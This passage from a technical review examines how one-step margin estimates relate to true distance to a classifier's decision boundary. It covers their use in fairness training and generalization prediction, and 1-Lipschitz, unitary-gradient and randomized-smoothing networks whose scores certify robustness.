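In *FaiR-N*, Sharma, Paydarfar and colleagues (2020) avoided second derivatives by dropping the denominator and using the absolute difference between the two logits as the distance. They wanted the people a classifier rejects to be equally far from approval, on average, whichever group they belong to. Their loss adds two terms to cross-entropy: the difference between the two groups' average distances to the boundary among rejected people, and the reciprocal of the average distance over everyone.

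They justify this by arguing that the gradient norm of the logit gap is close to 1 near the boundary, but they confuse two derivatives in the proof. At the boundary, a softmax probability changes by 0.25 per unit of logit gap, and they use this figure as the change per unit of input. The gradient norm need not be close to 1, because it grows with the scale of the logits.

Sharma and colleagues compared the logit gap with the full ratio on a census dataset used to predict income, and found that the logit gap did save time. They also ran a genetic algorithm that searches for the nearest input with the other label, and used the distances it found to measure the difference between men and women.

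| Training | Time | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two hidden layers | 318 s | 0.68 |
| Logit gap, two hidden layers | 324 s | 0.06 |
| Full ratio, two hidden layers | 472 s | 0.03 |
| Logit gap, four hidden layers | 345 s | 0.10 |
| Full ratio, four hidden layers | 632 s | 0.10 |

The 2018 experiments lacked this kind of check. The result supports both versions of the loss. Training on either quantity brought the groups' distances closer together in input space, so the improvement was not merely a change in the scores.

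However, the check covers only the difference between groups. Sharma and colleagues also report greater robustness, but they measure it by the average logit gap, which rose from 2.24 to 3.25 on a medical dataset. Multiplying every logit by 1.45 would produce the same increase without moving the boundary.

### Predicting the gap between training and test accuracy

Modern networks often classify nearly all their training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images varies a lot. The difference between training and test accuracy is called the generalization gap. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tried to predict this gap from one-step estimates on the training images alone.

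Jiang and colleagues computed the L2 estimate at the input and at three hidden layers, replacing x with each hidden layer's output. Hidden-layer distances need rescaling before networks can be compared. Scaling one ReLU layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged but increases distances measured at the first layer's output. To correct for this, they divided the distances at each layer by the square root of the total variance of that layer's values.

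"Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions" summarizes the distances at each of four layers with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and two limits for the extremes. It uses a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers to predict the generalization gap. To get a wide range of gaps, the experiments varied the width, regularization and other training settings, and gave some of the networks wrong labels for 20% of the images.

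The table gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, for networks left out of the fit.

| Networks | Number | All four layers | Input layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The predictions from four layers are very accurate, but the estimate at the input contributes much less and is useless on its own for the second set. Jiang and colleagues also compared a network with 55% test accuracy to one with 85%. The more accurate network had larger hidden-layer distances but slightly smaller input distances, so a larger input distance is not necessarily better.

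*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) calls margin-based metrics some of the strongest predictors of generalization in deep learning. The bound it builds on divides the logit gap by the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, a product that limits the size of the gradient at every input. Its claim is therefore not evidence that distance to the boundary in input space predicts generalization.

### Measuring only along directions in which the data vary

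*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) tests input distance as a predictor of generalization on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on that problem. The networks form eight groups, each trained on one dataset with varying settings. For each network, the paper averages the estimate over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. It then compares the networks' ranking by this average with their ranking by test accuracy, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

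The average correlation for the input estimate was only 0.24, and it was negative in two groups. The estimate at the first hidden layer did better, at 0.51.

Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary lies in the wrong kind of direction. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are always black, so a boundary that an image can reach only by brightening them says little about new digits. They therefore allowed the image to move only along the few directions in which the training data vary most, called principal components. If the rows of P are these directions, the estimate becomes

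$$\frac{F_k(x)}{\|P\,\nabla F_k(x)\|_2}.$$

Discarding the other directions can only shorten the gradient, so this constrained estimate is never smaller than the ordinary one. With three to eight components, the average correlation rose to 0.58. Replacing the single step with a DeepFool-style search in the same directions raised it further, to 0.66. The constrained distance still did poorly in one group, with a correlation of 0.23.

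### Whether a more accurate distance predicts better

The search improved the constrained distance but made the ordinary input distance a worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.09. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) examines this more closely. The modified search can step back after crossing the boundary and continues until the distance settles. Taking a quarter of each DeepFool step finds closer boundary points than taking full steps.

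| Distance | Study | One-step estimate | Search, full steps | Search, quarter steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Mouton and colleagues | 0.24 | not given | 0.09 |
| Input | Mouton | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| First hidden layer | Mouton | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Input, main directions only | Mouton and colleagues | 0.58 | not given | 0.66 |

The two figures for quarter steps at the input, 0.09 and 0.19, differ because of two groups of networks whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. Distances for these networks are about ten times smaller, and the earlier search probably stopped too soon on them. The later study used a stricter stopping rule for these networks.

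Measuring the ordinary distance more accurately therefore makes little difference to the prediction. The one-step estimate was often inaccurate, but it predicted poorly mainly because the distance to the nearest boundary, even when measured well, is only weakly related to test accuracy. More accurate measurement did help when the distance was measured along directions that matter for the data.

Mouton also compared the estimate with the quarter-step search on 500 training images, using ten networks from each of two groups, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on a similar dataset. The average estimate was too long for all ten CIFAR-10 networks and nearly right for the other group. For the erf network, by contrast, the estimate was usually far too short. None of the twenty networks was trained with a loss that rewards a large estimate, so an overestimate alone does not prove that a training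 loss has flattened the score.

### Distances in other directions

*Neural Expansion* (2026) uses a stepwise search to measure how far a training image can move in a chosen direction before its predicted label changes. As a small network trained on MNIST for ten epochs, the average distance towards other training images of the same class rose with test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with accuracy in the same way. Comparing many trained networks, as Jiang and colleagues did, is a harder test.

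Between epochs 1 and 50, the average distance over all the directions tested rose by about two thirds, but the distance fell in the directions to which the network was most sensitive. The nearest boundary can therefore move closer while the network improves, which may be why Jiang and colleagues found smaller input distances in the more accurate network.

*Neural Expansion* also measures how far a linear approximation of the last hidden layer stays accurate. After training, the approximation held about three times as far in the least sensitive directions as in the most sensitive ones. The one-step move goes in the direction that closes the gap fastest, which tends to be a sensitive one, so it relies on the linear approximation where it fails soonest.

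## Networks built so that the score equals the distance

Training can raise the one-step estimate without moving the boundary because nothing limits how steeply the score can change away from the training image. Some networks have such a limit built in. If the score gap cannot fall by more than one unit per unit of distance, a gap of 0.3 means the boundary is at least 0.3 away.

### The guarantee from a Lipschitz constant

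Take two classes and let F be the logit of one minus the logit of the other, so that the sign of F gives the label. F is L-Lipschitz if

$$|F(x)-F(z)| \le L\,\|x-z\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } z.$$

For a differentiable F, the smallest such L is the least upper bound on the gradient's dual norm over all inputs. If L is 1 and x* is the boundary point nearest to x, then F(x*) = 0 and

$$|F(x)| = |F(x)-F(x^*)| \le \|x-x^*\| = d(x).$$

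For any other L, the lower bound on the distance is |F(x)|/L. Like the Fast-Lip bound, it never exceeds the one-step estimate, which divides |F(x)| by the gradient norm at x. L limits the gradient norm at every input, while Fast-Lip's denominator limits it only near x. Where the gradient norm at x equals L, the one-step estimate equals the lower bound, so it cannot exceed the true distance.

With more than two classes, L usually limits the change in the whole vector of logits, and the gap between two logits can change faster than that. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give the general certificate, meaning a radius within which the label provably stays the same:

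$$\frac{f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c} f_k(x)}{L\,\sqrt[q]{2}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The q-th root of 2 comes from Hölder's inequality. The gap is the dot product of the two logits with the vector (1, −1), whose L_q norm is the q-th root of 2. This factor is √2 for L2 changes, 2 for L-infinity and 1 for L1. The factor is unnecessary for a network that directly limits the slope of every gap.

Any network built from standard layers other than attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the easy upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too large. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing all the logits by the Lipschitz constant L makes any such network 1-Lipschitz without changing a label. The constraint therefore does not in itself reduce accuracy, but the division also shrinks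 the gaps between logits, so the guaranteed distance may be close to zero.

*Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, which falls to zero about 0.07 away from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network's label is guaranteed not to change within about 0.24 of the image.

### Keeping every layer's constant at 1

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so a network made of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. In L2, the constant of a layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W. Orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1, are a common choice. There are three main ways to enforce the limit:

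- **A penalty in the loss** pushes WᵀW towards the identity matrix. It gets W close to orthogonal but gives no strict guarantee.
- **A formula for the weights** computes W from unconstrained parameters. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- **A constrained optimizer** starts with orthogonal weights and moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

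These methods stop the gradient from growing, but some let it shrink. An inactive ReLU, for instance, removes part of the gradient. The score then changes more slowly than the distance, so the certified distance is shorter than the true distance.

### Scores that are exact distances

The signed distance function of a two-class classifier is d(x) on one side of the boundary and −d(x) on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to prove that this function is 1-Lipschitz. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues prove that for any two-class classifier whose classes are closed sets, there is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same labels and has a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere. Requiring the score to be 1-Lipschitz therefore does not restrict the shape of the boundary.

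For the circle of radius 2, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of score. The gap 4 − ‖x‖² gave an estimate of 1.5 at two points whose true distances are 1 and 2. The gap 2 − ‖x‖ has the same boundary and a gradient norm of 1 everywhere except at the centre, and its absolute values at the two points are exactly 1 and 2.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, prove more generally that if F is smooth and its gradient has L2 norm 1 on an open set containing the boundary, then F equals the signed distance near the boundary. Along a path that starts at the boundary and follows the gradient, F rises by one unit per unit of length, so after a length s it equals s. F cannot fall faster than that along any path, so no path back to the boundary is shorter than s, and the distance to the boundary is exactly s.

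They call a classifier with this property a signed distance classifier. With several classes, the difference between every two logits must be the signed distance to the set where those two classes tie. The runner-up is then always the nearest rival, which is not true of ordinary networks, and the distance to the boundary is simply the top logit minus the second. The nearest boundary point is

$$x^* = x - \big(f_c(x)-f_s(x)\big)\,\nabla (f_c-f_s)(x),$$

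where s is the runner-up. This is the one-step move with a denominator of 1.

The definition restricts the boundaries when there are three or more classes. The gradients of three logits must each be one unit from each other, so they form the corners of an equilateral triangle. If three classes tie at a point where the logits are smooth, their boundaries therefore meet there at 120 degrees.

### Why a distance must have kinks

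If x has two nearest boundary points, moving straight towards either one reduces the distance by one unit per unit of movement. A differentiable function with gradient norm 1 falls that fast in only one direction, so the distance function is not differentiable at x.

At the centre of the circle, every boundary point is equally near. The score 2 − ‖x‖ still gives the right distance there, but it has no gradient, so it gives no direction to the boundary. Flat boundaries can also cause kinks if there is more than one. For example, the distance to the nearer of two parallel planes has a kink halfway between them.

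Brau, Rossolini and colleagues cite a 1996 theorem by Sakai that the only smooth functions on the whole input space with gradient norm 1 everywhere are affine. A smooth network that met this condition would be a linear classifier, with a single flat boundary. They therefore require a gradient norm of 1 only *almost* everywhere, which allows the network to have kinks.

This weaker condition no longer guarantees an exact distance far from the boundary, because the network may have kinks in the wrong places. Take the one-input score

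$$F(x) = 3 - \big|\,|x|-1\,\big|,$$

which has boundary points at −4 and 4. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kinks −1, 0 and 1. The true distance between the boundary points is 4 − |x|, whose only kink is at 0.

| x | Score and one-step estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

From x = 0.5, the one-step move also goes in the wrong direction. It ends at −2, where the score is still 2, while the nearest boundary point is at 4. The score is still a lower bound on the distance at every x.

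### How a unitary-gradient network works

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues built a convolutional network in which the gap between any two logits has gradient norm 1 almost everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient of the gap between classes h and k is

$$(W_h-W_k)\,J_L\cdots J_1,$$

where W_h and W_k are rows of the last layer's weight matrix and each J is the matrix of derivatives of one earlier layer. If JJᵀ is the identity for every layer, multiplying by J never changes the length of a row vector. It then remains to make W_h − W_k have length 1.

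ReLU does not satisfy the condition on J, but the absolute value does, because its slope is always 1 or −1. Sorting the values in pairs also satisfies it, because this only rearranges them. The convolutions and fully connected layers have orthogonal rows.

A layer with orthogonal rows cannot have more outputs than inputs, but image networks usually increase the number of channels in later layers. The network adds channels by rearranging pixels, which keeps the total number of values the same. It turns a 32-by-32 image with 3 channels into a 16-by-16 image with 12 channels, and both contain 3,072 values.

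One option for the last layer is to take orthogonal rows of length 1 and divide them by √2, so that the squared length of the difference between any two rows is ½ + ½ = 1. The other option is to adjust the rows numerically until every pair is one unit apart, which allows the rows to be longer than in the first option.

### How close the score came to the distance

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues trained unitary-gradient networks on CIFAR-10. With unscaled pixel values, their best network reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for the best of three earlier 1-Lipschitz designs. With normalized pixel values, the unitary-gradient network reached 72.7% and the best earlier design reached 79.0%. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues reached 88.2% with a small 1-Lipschitz network by tuning the loss for accuracy, so requiring gradient norms of exactly 1 still clearly lowered accuracy.

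In return, the certificates were much closer to the real distances. For networks trained on unscaled pixels, the table gives the average ratio of the certified distance to the distance found by a search.

| Network | Without pixel limits | With pixel limits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, 1-Lipschitz | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet, 1-Lipschitz | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| LipConvNet5, 1-Lipschitz | 0.74 | 0.58 |
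| Unitary-gradient versions | 0.93–0.95 | 0.70–0.71 |

The true distance lies between the certificate and the result of a successful search, so a ratio of 0.95 means that both are close to the true distance. In one test, the search failed to converge for some images (fewer than 20) and returned distances that were too short. The ratio is lower with pixel limits because the score does not account for them.

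Brau, Rossolini and colleagues also enlarged the images to 256 by 256 pixels, which raised accuracy to 78.5%. With these images, their network had the highest certified accuracy at every distance up to 0.5. Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that distance.

However, this comparison favours their network. Enlarging the image turns each pixel into 64, which makes L2 distances between images about eight times larger. The other networks first shrank the images back to 32 by 32, so they did not benefit from the enlargement. For an attacker who alters the original small image, a certificate of 0.5 on the enlarged one covers a change of only about 0.06. On images of the original size, their network's accuracy fell with distance at about the same relative rate as that of the other networks.

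### Learning the distance from one class

Another approach leaves the gradient free to be smaller than 1 and uses the training loss to push it up. With labels y of 1 and −1, the hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss for a 1-Lipschitz score f is

$$-y f(x) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - y f(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards large scores with the correct sign. Because the network cannot scale its score up, it can only produce large scores by making the score as steep as allowed between the boundary and the points. This term alone can produce a very inaccurate classifier, so the second term penalizes points whose score is on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of it.

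In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) use this loss when all training examples belong to one class, as in fault detection. They prove that, with suitable negative examples, the best possible 1-Lipschitz score differs from the signed distance to the edge of the data only by the margin m.

The method has to generate its own negative examples. It starts with random points and moves them towards the current boundary in small steps, each a fraction of the one-step move. It then trains the network to separate these points from the real data, and repeats. The one-step formula is suitable for moving the points because the network is piecewise affine and its gradient norm should approach 1 as training proceeds.

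The network was trained on one class of images and then scored images from all ten. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random image of the training class scores higher than a random image of another class. Guessing gives 50%. The certified figures hold for any change to an image up to the stated L2 size.

| Images | No change | Certified, 8/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
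| MNIST | 95.5% | 93.2% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 53.1% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

On CIFAR-10, two older methods without certificates reached 64.8%. When Béthune, Novello and colleagues trained on photographs of cats and used dogs as the other class, the AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They point out that straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two photographs are. This problem would remain even if the distance were exact.

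The same loss works well for shapes in two or three dimensions. Coiffier and Béthune (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields*, prove that the ideal score is exact at points more than *m* from the surface and wrong by at most 2*m* at closer points. At 100,000 random points around a test shape, their network's score never exceeded the true distance, while every method they compared it with sometimes did. The true distance has kinks at points with more than one nearest surface point. Their network is differentiable, so it cannot reproduce these kinks. Its gradient norm drops there instead, and they use this drop to find the points.

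### Where accuracy and certificates stand in 2026

Certified networks have become much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a constrained optimizer and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, which only rearrange values. It reports the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, its models have one to two billion parameters and improve certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an L2 distance of 1.

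More data also helps. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a study in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, and another in which artificially generated images added as much as 8%. Each further gain of 5% requires twice as much data, so according to the tutorial, these gains probably cannot continue indefinitely.

Transformers remain a problem because the products inside a standard attention layer mean that it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements that have one, but according to the tutorial, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

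Randomized smoothing offers a way round this for any classifier. It classifies many copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and takes the most common label. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels, the label is stable within an L2 distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is again a gap divided by a Lipschitz constant, since Ψ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz whatever the original network. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the distance is 1.16. The probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and each certificate takes many runs of the network.

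Deterministic certificates can fail too, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and a correct value of L. A common way to compute a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified distance that is too large. Iterations that approach the singular value from above avoid this error. The tutorial describes work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded at an even higher rate. Low-precision training, which LipNeXt uses to save computation, also makes the guarantee depend on rounding throughout training.
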